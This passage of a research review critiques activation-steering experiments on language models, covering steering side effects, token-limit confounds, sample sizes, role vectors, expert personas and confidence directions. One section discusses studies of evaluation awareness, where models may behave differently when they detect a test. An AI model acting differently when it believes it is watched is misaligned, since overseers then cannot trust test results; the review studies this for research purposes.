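A large vector weakens everything else in the activation, so it can lower performance whatever it represents. Raj tested how strongly four models could be steered while keeping accuracy losses within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on three multiple-choice benchmarks, which covered academic knowledge, science and common sense. With the 1-point limit, he found no usable strength for 32 of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction. Of the other 24, only nine kept both their effect and their accuracy on new questions. With the 3-point limit, 40 of 55 did. Part of this difference arises because it is hard to establish that a loss is under one point.

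Even the strengths that fitted the 3-point budget worsened results on other tests. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, fell by an average of 10.24 points. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 6.63% on Wikipedia articles, and this increase closely followed the size of the push. The maths figure is less certain than it looks, because Raj used only 64 questions and just 14 of the 56 conditions showed a clear fall on their own. Still, it makes sense that accuracy would fall more on word problems than on multiple choice, because the model has to write out a solution and one early mistake can spoil the rest.

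This is a serious problem for experiments on estimated ability, which often use maths questions. Raj's vectors were for behaviours such as sycophancy and refusal, which have no obvious connection to mathematical skill. If steering with them can lower a model's score by ten points, a ten-point fall after steering towards "I often make mistakes" is weak evidence that the model relies on an estimate of its own ability.

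Bas and Novak tested a wider range of steering strengths, from 1 to 20, in Llama 3.1 8B. Across their 50 behaviours, the target trait generally became more evident at low strengths, peaked and then faded, while coherence and relevance declined throughout. Steered answers averaged 44.0 out of 100 for relevance, against 78.6 and 82.4 for two models instructed to show the behaviour. Average coherence was 49.3, against about 88 for the instructed models. These averages cover all trials, so they may overstate the harm at a carefully chosen strength. The steady decline is more informative because it gives no reason to assume that weak steering is harmless.

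Damage from steering explains a fall in accuracy much better than it explains a rise, but it can raise accuracy if it happens to disrupt a tendency that causes errors.

### Format, labels and letter preferences

Automatic graders usually look for an answer in a particular form, such as a number in a box at the end of the solution. A vector that makes a model sound casual might lead it to finish with "so it's 12" and no box, and the grader would mark a correct solution wrong. A vector for doubt might lead the model to offer two answers. Researchers can check for this by regrading the same outputs with a more lenient rule. If most of the effect disappears, steering mainly changed the format.

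Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem, but steering can make a model favour an answer label whether or not it is correct. Shih and colleagues gave the correct answer one of two arbitrary labels and then swapped the labels. Without steering, Qwen followed the new assignment on 93.3% of the pairs and Llama on 70.3%. The steering effect did not swap with the labels, and part of it stayed with the same label whether or not that label was correct. A confidence vector that happens to favour the letter A would raise accuracy on any test where A is right more often than average, without helping the model to solve anything. Giving each question twice, with the options in a different order, exposes such a preference.

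### Token limits and the edit that stopped a model looping

Reasoning models can write tens of thousands of tokens before they answer, so researchers limit the length of their output. Steering can then raise the score just by making the model finish within the limit. The clearest example involves no self-representation. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, a large OpenAI model, to improve the maths of a very small one, Qwen3.5-0.8B, without training it. Astra changed 0.016% of the small model's weights, and the small model's score on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 maths problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

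Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains how the edit works. Qwen3.5-0.8B tends to get stuck repeating the same few lines, and 93% of its MATH-500 answers ran into the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. The difference between the average activations gave a "loop direction" u, which is an ordinary difference in means. Astra then edited the matrices through which the MLPs in layers 15 and 19 write to the residual stream. Each column w of such a matrix is a vector that the MLP can add, and the edit replaces it with

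w′ = w − α(u·w)u

With α = 1, the column no longer contributes anything along the loop direction. With α = 6, a contribution of +1 becomes −5, so whatever used to push the model towards looping now pushes it away. Astra tried several versions on practice problems:

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| All columns, α = 1 | 33% |
| All columns, α = 2 | 43% |
| All columns, α = 3 | 48% |
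| Random direction | 12.5% |
| 64 columns per layer, α = 6 | 55% |

Astra changed weights, but Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that the result is a form of activation steering. The edited layers push activations along a fixed direction, by an amount that depends on the current activation.

The result would pass many of the tests described so far. The gain is large, it grows with strength over the first three settings, and a random direction produces very little improvement. Accuracy also rose from 13.8% to 67.1% on GSM8K and from 21.0% to 62.3% on an instruction-following test. Yet the direction came from a contrast between repetition and progress, and had nothing to do with how able or confident the model is. The share of MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit fell from 93% to 33.1%, which accounts for much of the improvement.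 Astra's attempt to improve Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, made no meaningful difference.

Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, reports that the unedited Qwen model scored 41.0% on MATH-500 with its thinking mode switched off. The model could therefore already solve many of these problems, and the comparison with a looping model overstated how much the edit improved mathematical ability.

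Syed also trained a much smaller edit, of 1,398 weights, and compared it with Astra's:

| | Astra's edit | Syed's edit |
|---|---|---|
| Score with a limit of 4,096 tokens | 6.7% | 39.5% |
| Score with a limit of 32,768 tokens | 52.1% | 45.7% |
| Answers finished at the higher limit | 67.8% | 87.6% |
| Finished answers that were correct | 76.8% | 52.2% |

Which edit looks better depends on the limit. The last two rows help explain why, since each score at the higher limit is the share of answers finished multiplied by the share of those that were correct. Astra's edit lets the model think for longer, and Syed's makes it stop early. The problems the model fails to finish are probably harder than average, so the higher figure for Astra's edit (76.8% against 52.2%) does not show that the model reasons better with it.

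Something similar could easily happen with a confidence vector. Looping text in small models contains many phrases like "Wait, let me reconsider", so a direction from hesitant to confident reasoning might point partly away from the loop direction. Adding it would then raise the score by reducing looping, and the researcher might conclude that confidence improves maths. The researcher could check for this by removing the component along the loop direction from the confidence vector and steering again. Another check is to look only at problems the model finishes under every condition, although this leaves out any benefit from confidence helping the model finish.

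Dropping unfinished answers can also hide effects. Raj compared answers in matched sets of three, with negative steering, no steering and positive steering. He left out 12 of 288 sets because at least one answer in each had not ended after 4,096 tokens. The unfinished answers all came from Llama 3.1, under negative refusal steering or positive hallucination steering. Leaving out these sets keeps the comparison fair for the remaining questions, but it removes some of the cases in which steering did the most damage. In a test of ability, it seems better to count unfinished answers as wrong and report how many there were.

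### When a direction does not mean what its label says

Even if a vector for estimated ability passes all of these checks and improves maths performance, it might not work by changing the model's estimate of its own ability. The vector's label comes from the texts the researcher used to derive it, and may not describe the vector's effect on later layers.

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector to steer a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. One of the tasks was writing with negative sentiment. At each strength, the vector steered only towards the task assigned to that strength. He also trained two vectors that each produced a different behaviour, but whose sum produced an unrelated third one.

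These results conflict with the common assumptions that a longer vector means more of the same concept and that adding two vectors combines their concepts. Most steering experiments rely on the first assumption. A researcher might find that a vector raises a model's stated confidence at α = 1 and improves its maths at α = 4, and attribute the improvement to greater confidence. Hewitt's result means that this explanation also needs evidence at α = 4. At any strength that improves the maths, the vector should also change other behaviour that depends on the model's estimate of its own ability, such as its predictions of its own success or its willingness to hand over a problem.

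One objection is that Hewitt's vectors are artificial, because he optimised them to behave this way, while a difference in means comes from activations that the model produces naturally. Hewitt replies that averages of activations are odd objects too, and that trained vectors generally steer better. He asks anyone who relies on naturalness to define it precisely, but accepts that a suitable definition may exist and that some directions may really be linear. The objection does seem to limit what his result implies for self-representations, because he proved that such vectors exist, not that an ordinary difference between "expert" and "error-prone" prompts is likely to be one. Even so, it is no longer safe to assume that a vector's label holds at every steering strength.

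Shih and colleagues count an intervention as changing a model's internal state only if later computation uses the new value in the way that state should be used; a change in behaviour alone is not enough. To build such a case, they trained 7-billion-parameter models to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of the state was a single bit that depended on the order of the moves. When they flipped this bit in one model's activations without changing the written text, the model applied the next move to the flipped state 80% of the time under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for control edits. When they changed the next move, the answer changed to match, which could not have happened if the edit had simply favoured a particular output.

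The equivalent for estimated ability would be a vector whose effect depends on the situation. A lower estimate should make a model ask for help when help is available and check its work when it isn't. It should make little difference when the model can do neither. A general bias towards cautious wording would not produce that pattern of actions.

Steering can also imitate a change of state without directly changing the state. In the same trained model, Shih and colleagues built a function vector, a steering vector made by averaging the outputs of a few attention heads. It produced the intended next state in 64.3% of new examples, not far below the rate for the direct edit. But only 5.7 to 13.4% of the vector's squared length lay in the directions they had identified as holding the bit.

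They also tested whether steering recreates the activation a model has when it does the task normally. For each of their two tasks, past tense in Qwen and Spanish in Llama, they compared prompts containing correct examples with prompts containing shuffled answers. The steering vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the two activations. When scaled down to that length, they produced less than 2% of the reference effect. Copying the correct prompt's activation into that one layer did no better. At least in these two cases, the vectors worked by pushing the activation much further than the task itself would.

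A further test added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one, leaving only the changes made by the layers in between. If those layers had put the model into a lasting "translate into Spanish" state, the effect should have survived. Fourteen vectors across the two models had a clear effect without subtraction, and early subtraction erased the task-specific part for all of them. Much of the effect survived only if the subtraction came late, at layers 22 to 24 of 28 in Qwen and 18 to 25 of 32 in Llama. By those depths, unrelated vectors were also affecting the answer.

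Although subtracting the vector early removed its effect, the model may still have used it as a representation of the task. A genuine signal could stay in the residual stream until a late layer reads it, and subtracting it before then would remove its effect too. The result is evidence only against the idea that early layers quickly turn the vector into a state that sustains itself. Shih and colleagues also changed only the last token of the prompt, so they could have missed a state held at other tokens. If someone ran this test on a "self" vector, an effect that survived early subtraction would be good evidence that the model had taken up a new estimate of itself, but losing the effect would be inconclusive.

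### How many questions a test needs

All these comparisons require enough questions. Suppose a model gets 80% of problems right and steering raises this to 85%. If the steered and unsteered models answer separate random samples of questions, the number needed in each condition is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, known as 80% power. Putting in 0.80 and 0.85 gives

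n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 900

so the two conditions need about 1,800 questions between them. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number. With 16 questions, as in an experiment on estimated ability in the next section, one answer changes the score by 6.25 points, which is already more than the whole effect in this example.

Pairing, which means giving both versions of the model the same questions, usually reduces the number a great deal. Some problems are easy and others are hard, and in separate samples this variation adds noise. With pairing, a question that both versions get right or both get wrong drops out of the comparison. What matters is how many answers change from wrong to right and how many change from right to wrong. If s is the share of questions whose result changes and d is the net gain, the approximate number needed is

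n = [1.96√s + 0.84√(s − d²)]² / d²

For the same rise from 80% to 85%, this gives:

| Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 0.5% | about 190 |
| 7.5% | 2.5% | about 310 |
| 12.5% | 7.5% | about 625 |
| 17% | 12% | about 910 |

The last row is what we would expect if the two results on each question were independent, in which case pairing helps almost not at all. Weak steering that changes few answers should be closer to the first two rows. Strong steering that changes many answers in both directions needs more questions to detect the same net gain.

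Syed used pairing to test a model that combined Astra's edit with Syed's own larger edit, which changed 139,750 weights and was applied at half strength. The combined model scored 62.2% on MATH-500, 10.1 percentage points higher than Astra's edit alone. It did better on 135 problems and worse on 54, an imbalance that would arise by chance about three times in a billion.

Even with pairing, scores vary because the model picks its words partly at random. Syed ran one edited model twice on the same 500 problems, changing only the random choices, and it scored 41.0% and then 44.8%. That gap is nearly as large as the five-point effect in the example above. To reduce this variation, researchers can have the model always choose the most probable token, or sample several answers per question and average their scores. They also need to compare the steered model directly with the random control on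 the same questions. If one vector produces a clear gain over the unsteered model and the other produces a slightly smaller, unclear gain, that does not show that the two vectors' effects differ.

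## Steering a model's estimate of its own ability

Li and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, away from "a small model that often makes mistakes" and towards "a mathematical expert". Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 25% to 44%. They take this as evidence that the steering direction affects the quality of the model's reasoning as well as its style. If they are right, this is a clear case of a self-representation affecting performance. But they tested only 16 questions, and several details suggest that the model had too little room to finish its answers.

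### Six contrasts, five models

Li and colleagues studied six properties. For each one they wrote a pair of opposing instructions and placed them before the same questions.

| Property | Positive prompt | Negative prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated ability | You are a mathematical expert | You are a small model that often makes mistakes |
| Being evaluated | Your answer will be scored | A friend is asking casually |
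| Perceived risk | Errors have consequences | Just a practice problem |
| Effort | Answer immediately | Take your time, show all reasoning |
| Audience | Explain to a PhD researcher | Explain to a 5-year-old |
| Intentionality | Give a precise, factual answer | Explore the topic creatively |

The researchers used four Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 14, 30 and 235 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama-4-Scout, with 109 billion. For each model and property, they trained a probe at every layer, held back a fifth of the examples for testing, and kept the layer where the probe did best. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The probes for estimated ability were right 68% of the time in the 0.6B model, 80% in the 14B, 100% in the 30B and 235B, and 71% in Llama.

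They then steered with the probe's direction while the models solved GSM8K problems in thinking mode. They measured accuracy and computed a composite score for each property, using weights they chose by hand. For estimated ability, the score rises with answer length, section headings, numbered steps, mathematical typesetting and words like "clearly", and falls with hedges like "maybe". It measures how expert an answer looks, so a wrong answer with neat headings would score well.

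Steering changed this score far less than the prompts did. In the 14B model, the gap between the "expert" and "often makes mistakes" prompts was 2.11 points, while the gap between positive and negative steering was 0.29. In the 30B model, the gap was 1.88 points for the prompts and 0.14 for steering, and the steering effect was in the wrong direction. Even a large change in style may not change the answer. On a question about a bank account, the 30B model wrote 2,292 tokens after the "expert" prompt and 810 after the "often makes mistakes" prompt, and got the correct answer, 4, both times.

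Accuracy under steering was as follows, with the number of correct answers in brackets.

| Model | Questions | Towards "makes mistakes" | No steering | Towards "expert" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 200 | 14% (28) | 16% (32) | 17% (34) |
| Qwen3-14B | 16 | 25% (4) | 38% (6) | 44% (7) |
| Qwen3-30B | 16 | 88% (14) | 88% (14) | 81% (13) |

The bracketed numbers are calculated from the published percentages, and those for the 0.6B model are approximate because of rounding. Li and colleagues do not report accuracy under steering for the two largest models.

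### What sixteen questions can show

The rise from 25% to 44% is the difference between steering towards "makes mistakes" and steering towards "expert". Compared with no steering, the 14B model gave one more correct answer when steered towards "expert" and two fewer when steered towards "makes mistakes".

Assuming that each condition used the same 16 questions, the strongest evidence for an effect would be three answers changing from wrong to right and none changing the other way. If steering did nothing, each changed answer would be equally likely to go either way, and all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. The exact two-sided p-value is therefore at least 0.25, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. If four answers improved and one got worse, it would be 0.375.

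The supporting evidence from style is also weaker than it sounds. Li and colleagues report a 57% drop in hedging, but across 16 short answers that is a drop from about seven hedges to three.

Steering the 30B model towards "expert" lowered its score by one correct answer. A difference that small hardly needs an explanation, since the model's score with no steering ranged from 81% to 94%, a spread of two questions, across the runs for the six properties. The explanation suggested by Li and colleagues, that larger models entangle the representation of ability more deeply with other information, may still be true. The same caution applies to their claim that steering the 30B model towards brevity improved its accuracy from 81% to 88%, a change from 13 correct answers to 14. The accompanying 28% cut in length, from 686 words to 491, is more impressive, though from the same small sample.

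The 0.6B model provides the only reasonably large test, and its scores rise in the predicted order. But Li and colleagues don't report how many answers changed, so it's unclear whether the six extra correct answers mean anything. The p-value would be 0.03 if six answers improved and none got worse, but about 0.4 if 20 improved and 14 got worse. Steering the same model along the effort direction gave 18%, 16% and 18%, so steering in either direction appeared to add two points. Differences of this size therefore look like noise. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so a larger run on the 14B model would be an obvious next step.

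### Did the 14B model have room to answer?

The 14B model's unsteered score of 38% is suspiciously low for its size, given that the 30B model got 88% on the same kind of problem. Li and colleagues limited answers to 256 tokens in an earlier 30B run, but they call those results an artifact and replaced them with a run that allowed 4,096. They don't state a token limit for the 14B model.

The 14B results probably also come from a run limited to 256 tokens. The model's answers averaged 158, 147 and 148 words in the three conditions, and about the same when Li and colleagues steered "being evaluated" instead. We would expect such similar averages if nearly every answer stopped at the same limit, and 256 tokens of mathematical text is roughly 150 words. The 30B model averaged about 500 words on the same task with the higher limit. Only four or five of the 14B model's 16 answers contained a boxed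 final result, compared with 13 of 16 for the 30B model. This is an inference from the published averages, and checking the full outputs would settle it. The limit can't have been 256 tokens for the 0.6B model, whose answers averaged about 285 words.

If the limit did cut off most of the 14B answers, the score mainly reflects how often the model reached a result in time. Steering towards "expert" reduced self-corrections from 1.19 to 0.75 per answer. A model that corrects itself less often reaches its answer sooner, which would raise the score under a tight limit even if its mathematics were no better. Under a generous limit, the same change could lower the score, because some of those corrections would have caught mistakes.

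*SelectTTRL* (2026) gives examples of steering changing a score in this way. It steers Qwen3-8B along a direction that it links to correct answers. With α = +0.5, a repetitive answer that had reached the token limit became a correct solution of 578 tokens. With α = −0.5, a previously correct solution repeated an unfinished step until it reached the limit. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, positive steering raised accuracy from 30.00% to 33.33%, a gain equivalent to one problem. Accuracy was also higher than the average for five random directions of the same length, but doubling the steering strength reduced it.

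Li and colleagues do not report a random-direction control for their own steering. This control matters more than usual here because their push was so small. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), which steers models towards and away from roles to reduce flattery, also uses vectors of length 1, but multiplies them by 200 in a Qwen model and 2,000 in a Gemma model. Li and colleagues multiplied theirs by 1. The models and layers differ, so the comparison is rough. Still, even a tiny disturbance can change one word early in a long solution, which can then change the rest. Any direction might therefore change a few answers out of 16, and testing a random one would show how many.

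### What the probes detected

Even if a larger run confirmed the 14B result, it would still be unclear whether the direction represents the model's estimate of its own ability. Li and colleagues argue that their six directions are general internal states rather than shortcuts specific to one kind of task. Their evidence is that the probes work on a new task, the directions are almost at right angles to one another, and steering with all six at once changes several properties together.

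The new task was SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The probes for estimated ability, trained on maths, were right 53% of the time in the 0.6B model, 97% in the 14B, 81% in the 30B, and 75% in both the 235B and Llama. These results rule out a detector that works only on maths problems. However, the same sentences came before the new questions, so a probe that had simply learned to recognise the words "mathematical expert" would do just as well on history as on algebra. A more demanding test would be to reword those sentences, or to remove them and check whether the probe predicts which questions the model gets right.

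The figures for the two largest models, the 235B model and Llama, probably come from very few examples. A fifth of Li and colleagues' 400 examples would give a test set of 80, and the 14B results fit that size. But every probe accuracy they list for the two largest models is a multiple of one seventh (0.14, 0.29, 0.43 and so on), which suggests a test set of seven items and a full set of about 35. On SimpleQA, the accuracies for these two models are all multiples of a quarter, which suggests four test items.

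A probe that gets seven out of seven right is probably detecting something, since guessing would do that only once in 128 attempts. But a perfect score on seven items is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 59%. Llama's 71% would be five out of seven, and guessing would do at least that well 23% of the time. Li and colleagues also chose the best of 48 layers. Their conclusion that Llama represents these states less well than Qwen therefore has very little support.

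No two of the six directions in any model had a cosine similarity above 0.25, and the average was below 0.06, so the probes did not all learn the same thing. But these low similarities don't show that each probe learned something meaningful, because two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. For example, Llama's audience probe scored below chance, yet its similarity to each of the other five directions was 0.00.

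The last test added all six directions at once while the models answered 16 SimpleQA questions. Of the six composite scores, one moved as predicted in the 0.6B model, three in the 14B, five in the 30B, four in the 235B and three in Llama. The total is 16 out of 30, about what chance would give. Li and colleagues emphasise that the count mostly rises with size among the Qwen models, but if each score were equally likely to go up or down, at least one of the five models would get five or more 44% of the time.

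They also describe a change in the 30B model's answers that the counts don't capture. Asked when Gordon Plotkin won a programming-languages award from the Association for Computing Machinery, the unsteered model wrote 739 words that suggested 2001 and repeatedly expressed doubt. With all six directions added, it answered "2001" in 53 words with no hedging. Plotkin won the award in 2010, so in this case steering removed the hedging without correcting the answer.

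### A signal that models encode but may not use

The audience contrast is Li and colleagues' main example of "read-only" information, which a model encodes but doesn't use. The probe for this contrast was 99% accurate in the 30B model, yet steering along the probe's direction changed the composite score for technical language by only −0.04, and by −0.05 in the 14B model.

Their result for the 235B model conflicts with this. Steering towards the researcher made that model's answers less technical, the opposite of the expected effect. The change was −0.50, one of the larger effects in that model. When they added all six directions together, the same score rose by 0.85, the largest increase for any property in any model, although the other five directions may have caused it. They don't report how many questions they used in the single-direction 235B run. These figures aren't enough to conclude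 that the direction is active in the largest model, but they don't support the general claim that it is inert either.

Even for the 14B and 30B models, the result may have a less interesting explanation than a read-only signal. The push may have been too weak, or the probe may have found a direction that reveals the instruction but isn't the one that later layers act on. The models clearly do use the instruction, since the 30B model's answers were 1.4 times as long for the researcher as for the child. A stronger push and a difference-in-means direction would help show which explanation is right.

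### Steering "being evaluated"

Test scores could be misleading if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, so researchers have steered models' representation of being evaluated more often than their estimate of their own ability. If models try harder when they think someone is grading them, strengthening this representation should improve accuracy. Li and colleagues found no sign of this. Their 14B model gave 6 correct answers out of 16 when steered away from "being evaluated", 6 without steering, and 5 when steered towards it. The 30B model gave 13, 14 and 13 under the same conditions.

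The style of the answers changed in the opposite way to what they expected. In the 30B model, contractions such as "let's" doubled from 2.44 to 4.88 per answer as steering went from negative to positive, although the prompt about scoring had made the model more formal. They attributed this to a mismatch between the steering direction and the composite score. Another possibility is that the steering direction does not represent being evaluated in a form that the model uses.

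*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* measures a different outcome, whether models mention that they may be in a test. Its steering direction comes from 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt begins "You are talking to a real user" and the other begins "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The models answered 1,000 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to be dishonest. Another language model rated each answer from 0 (no awareness of a test) to 3 (changing the answer because of that awareness). Without steering, at least 93.9% of each model's answers got a 0. Steering towards "evaluation" raised the average rating by up to 1.5 in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. In Qwen3-32B the effect varied erratically between layers, and at some settings the model returned nothing.

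In unsteered models, a prompt's position along this direction hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no better than a random direction's. So adding the direction can make a model talk about tests, but the direction doesn't seem to be the normal cause of such talk. The added vectors were also very large. One setting in the Qwen3-8B runs, α = −0.8, adds a vector 80% as long as a typical activation.

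When *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) steers Qwen3-32B in the same way, the model occasionally reasons that its job is to *administer* an evaluation. A second round of grading removed these cases, but they show that the vector can make the model talk about evaluation without making it think that it is being evaluated.

Changing the prompt may also work better than steering. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies a model that outputs a particular marker more often when its situation looks like a test. Adding a sentence saying the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker's frequency close to zero on every dataset, while the steering vectors had less effect. The best vector steered the model without reducing its performance. But these three studies are mainly about whether a model shows signs of recognising a test. The only accuracy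 figures here for steering "being evaluated" come from the small runs by Li and colleagues.

### Role vectors

In *Designing Role Vectors to Improve LLM Inference Behaviour*, Potertì, Seveso and Mercorio (2025) steered models towards professions and measured their accuracy. They had a language model write 128 requests for each of 29 roles, such as mathematician, doctor and lawyer. For each role, they subtracted the mean activation on 128 general requests from the mean activation on the role's requests. They then added the resulting vector to the activations of seven models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, while the models answered 2,457 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge.

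They give full results for Qwen-7B. These are its accuracies in four of the eight subject areas with α = 3:

| Role vector | Maths | Electrical engineering and computing | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 46% | 62% | 54% |
| Mathematician | 30% | 51% | 57% | 50% |
| Electronics technician | 30% | 50% | 60% | 49% |
| Chemist | 29% | 49% | 59% | 52% |
| Lawyer | 22% | 46% | 62% | 56% |

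Matching roles raised accuracy most in maths, by about six points, and the data scientist and web developer vectors produced similar gains in engineering and computing. In most other subjects, the best matching vector added two or three points. For instance, the doctor vector raised accuracy in medicine from 62% to 65% at α = 1. The psychologist vector did not improve accuracy in psychology. Potertì and colleagues report that the larger models improved mostly in the matching subject and related ones, while the smaller models also improved in unrelated subjects.

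The maths gain is hard to interpret because the questions have four options and the unsteered model scored 24%, no better than guessing. Potertì and colleagues also chose the layer and token for each vector by its score on the same questions they used to report the result. In Qwen-7B, an average of 44 directions per role beat the unsteered model, so they picked each winner from at least 44 candidates on average. If the model guessed at random every time, the best of 50 runs on the 287 maths questions would beat the average by nearly six points, as much as the mathematician vector gained. This calculation overstates the effect of picking the best run, since runs at neighbouring layers give similar answers and are not independent. Measuring the final result on separate questions, as Raj did, would have avoided the problem.

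Selection on the maths questions can't explain the other gains in maths. Potertì and colleagues chose the electronics technician vector for its score in engineering and the chemist vector for its score in natural science, yet both helped with maths about as much as the mathematician vector did. The gains may be real, but they don't seem to come from mathematical expertise. The vectors could be moving the model towards technical subjects in general. They might also be correcting a tendency to favour one answer letter, which would be enough to raise the score of a model that is only guessing.

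A shift of topic is to be expected from their method. The requests are ones a person in the role would make, such as how to analyse a chemical compound, and include no statement that the model is a chemist. The vector therefore reflects the difference between chemistry requests and general ones, and provides little evidence about any belief the model has about itself.

Potertì and colleagues checked whether the vectors carried the intended role by asking each steered model what a meaningless symbol represents. Claude 3.5 Haiku then judged whether the reply related to the role. It did for only 16% of the 6,810 directions that improved accuracy in the matching subject, ranging from 6% in the smallest Qwen model to 30% in Gemma-2-9B. A reply passed if it contained material from the role's field, so the test could not distinguish "I am a chemist" from "this is about chemistry".

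They also removed each role's best direction from every layer of Qwen-7B. Removing the mathematician direction lowered maths accuracy from 24% to 23% and left the other subjects almost unchanged. But removing the statistician direction reduced medicine from 62% to 20% and psychology from 66% to 20%, which is worse than guessing. A model that loses its sense of being a statistician should not lose its knowledge of medicine, so that direction must carry something the model needs to answer questions at all.

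### A closer approach to roles as self-descriptions

Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, make this criticism of the method and build their vectors differently. They ask a model the same question twice, once with a system prompt that gives it an occupation and once with its default prompt, and subtract the activations so that the question's topic cancels out. They average over questions from inside and outside the occupation's field so that the vector doesn't just reflect a specialist talking about their own subject.

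Some of the six roles are deliberately similar, such as a corporate lawyer who handles mergers and a professor of corporate law. The vectors passed every test of whether they represent a particular role. Repeated extractions for the same role gave nearly the same vector, and each vector was closer to others for its own role than to those for any other role. This held in both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

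Steering with these role representations raised the share of answers that a judge found coherent and fully in role by up to 22.8 percentage points in Qwen, but only up to 7.0 in Llama. In Qwen this at best matched an ordinary role prompt, and in Llama it fell about 20 points short of one. Adding weak steering to the prompt raised the share by another 5.0 to 7.8 points wherever the answers stayed coherent. Steering did not make the role fade more slowly over a 30-turn conversation than it did with a prompt alone. So a model can have a stable, distinct representation of its assigned role that has little influence on its behaviour, at least when researchers add it at one site and at strengths that keep the text coherent.

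These experiments measure how well a model plays a role, not whether it answers more questions correctly. For accuracy, Sampedro Mazon and colleagues cite a different 2025 experiment, by Wang and others, who started from the same kind of prompt difference but built the vector from SAE latents. Steering models towards two roles, one of them a mathematics teacher, beat the corresponding role prompts on arithmetic and common-sense questions in most settings tested. This result is more relevant to performance than the MMLU results because the vector comes from telling the model what it is. But a mathematics teacher also explains step by step, and a vector that encouraged this habit could raise accuracy without changing the model's estimate of its ability.

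### Telling a model that it is an expert

If a model performed better when it had a high estimate of its own ability, we might expect putting "You are an expert" in the prompt to help too. Such prompts have had mixed results, and the gains are mostly small.

In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on more than 21,000 questions from 27 tasks, including GSM8K. Prompts such as "You are an expert in math" either helped or made no significant difference in 78 to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. They often made no significant difference. In one of the most favourable cases, Llama-3.1-70B improved on 37% of the tasks when the prompt named a fairly specific field of expertise. When the prompt named a very narrow field, Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of the tasks, twice as many as it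 improved on.

They also tried descriptions that should not matter, such as a name or favourite colour. In the worst cases, these lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points. Telling a model its level of education, from "uneducated" to graduate level, had inconsistent or negligible effects on many tasks. A sentence about expertise may therefore change a model's score for reasons that have little to do with expertise.

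Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found a clearer drop in accuracy, from 71.6% on MMLU with no persona to 68.0% with a very short expert description and 66.3% with a long one. They suggest that the description puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts. In one example, Mistral-7B correctly gave 35/36 as the probability of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but after a description of a maths expert it began by adding 3 and 6 and got the problem wrong. Expert descriptions did improve scores when a judge rated format and tone. This fits the results of Li and colleagues, whose "expert" prompt changed how an answer looked much more reliably than steering changed its correctness.

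*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier work that personas do not uniformly improve performance. It argues that the accuracy of final answers is too narrow a measure, because a persona can add both depth and unsupported details.

Most of this research compares an expert description with none, whereas Li and colleagues compared "expert" with "often makes mistakes". Their 14B model answered two fewer questions correctly when they steered it towards mistakes, and only one more when they steered it towards expertise. If any of this effect is real, much of it could come from the model imitating a poor mathematician, which studies that test only expert prompts would not detect.

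Hu and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. Both improved on reasoning, coding and science questions with almost any persona, and an expert matching the subject did no better than a random one. Hu and colleagues attribute the gain to the extra text, which seems to prompt longer reasoning. The Qwen3 models that Li and colleagues steered also reason at length before they answer. A repeat of their experiment would therefore benefit from two controls, a random direction and a vector of the same strength taken from an irrelevant description of the model, such as its favourite colour.

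## Steering confidence while a model reasons

A model's confidence in a particular answer is easier to study than its general estimate of its own ability. A reasoning model usually arrives at its answer several times before it stops, and researchers can assess its confidence each time. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues used these repeated answers to find a confidence direction, then steered three models along it during reasoning. They drew 828 questions from five benchmarks, far more than Li and colleagues had used.

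### From stated confidence to backtracking

The models were Qwen 3 32B, Olmo 3 32B Think and R1-Distill 32B, a Qwen model trained to reason using outputs from DeepSeek's R1. The benchmarks were GSM8K, two sets of hard maths problems (AIME 2026 and OMEGA-500), and two tests of science and general knowledge (GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro). Each model wrote four solutions to each question, with a limit of 32,768 tokens.

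Another language model then marked the answer proposals, which are sentences where the solution reaches an answer and could plausibly stop. Solutions contained about eight proposals on average, but roughly 87% of solutions contained only one distinct answer, so the models were usually rechecking an answer they never changed.

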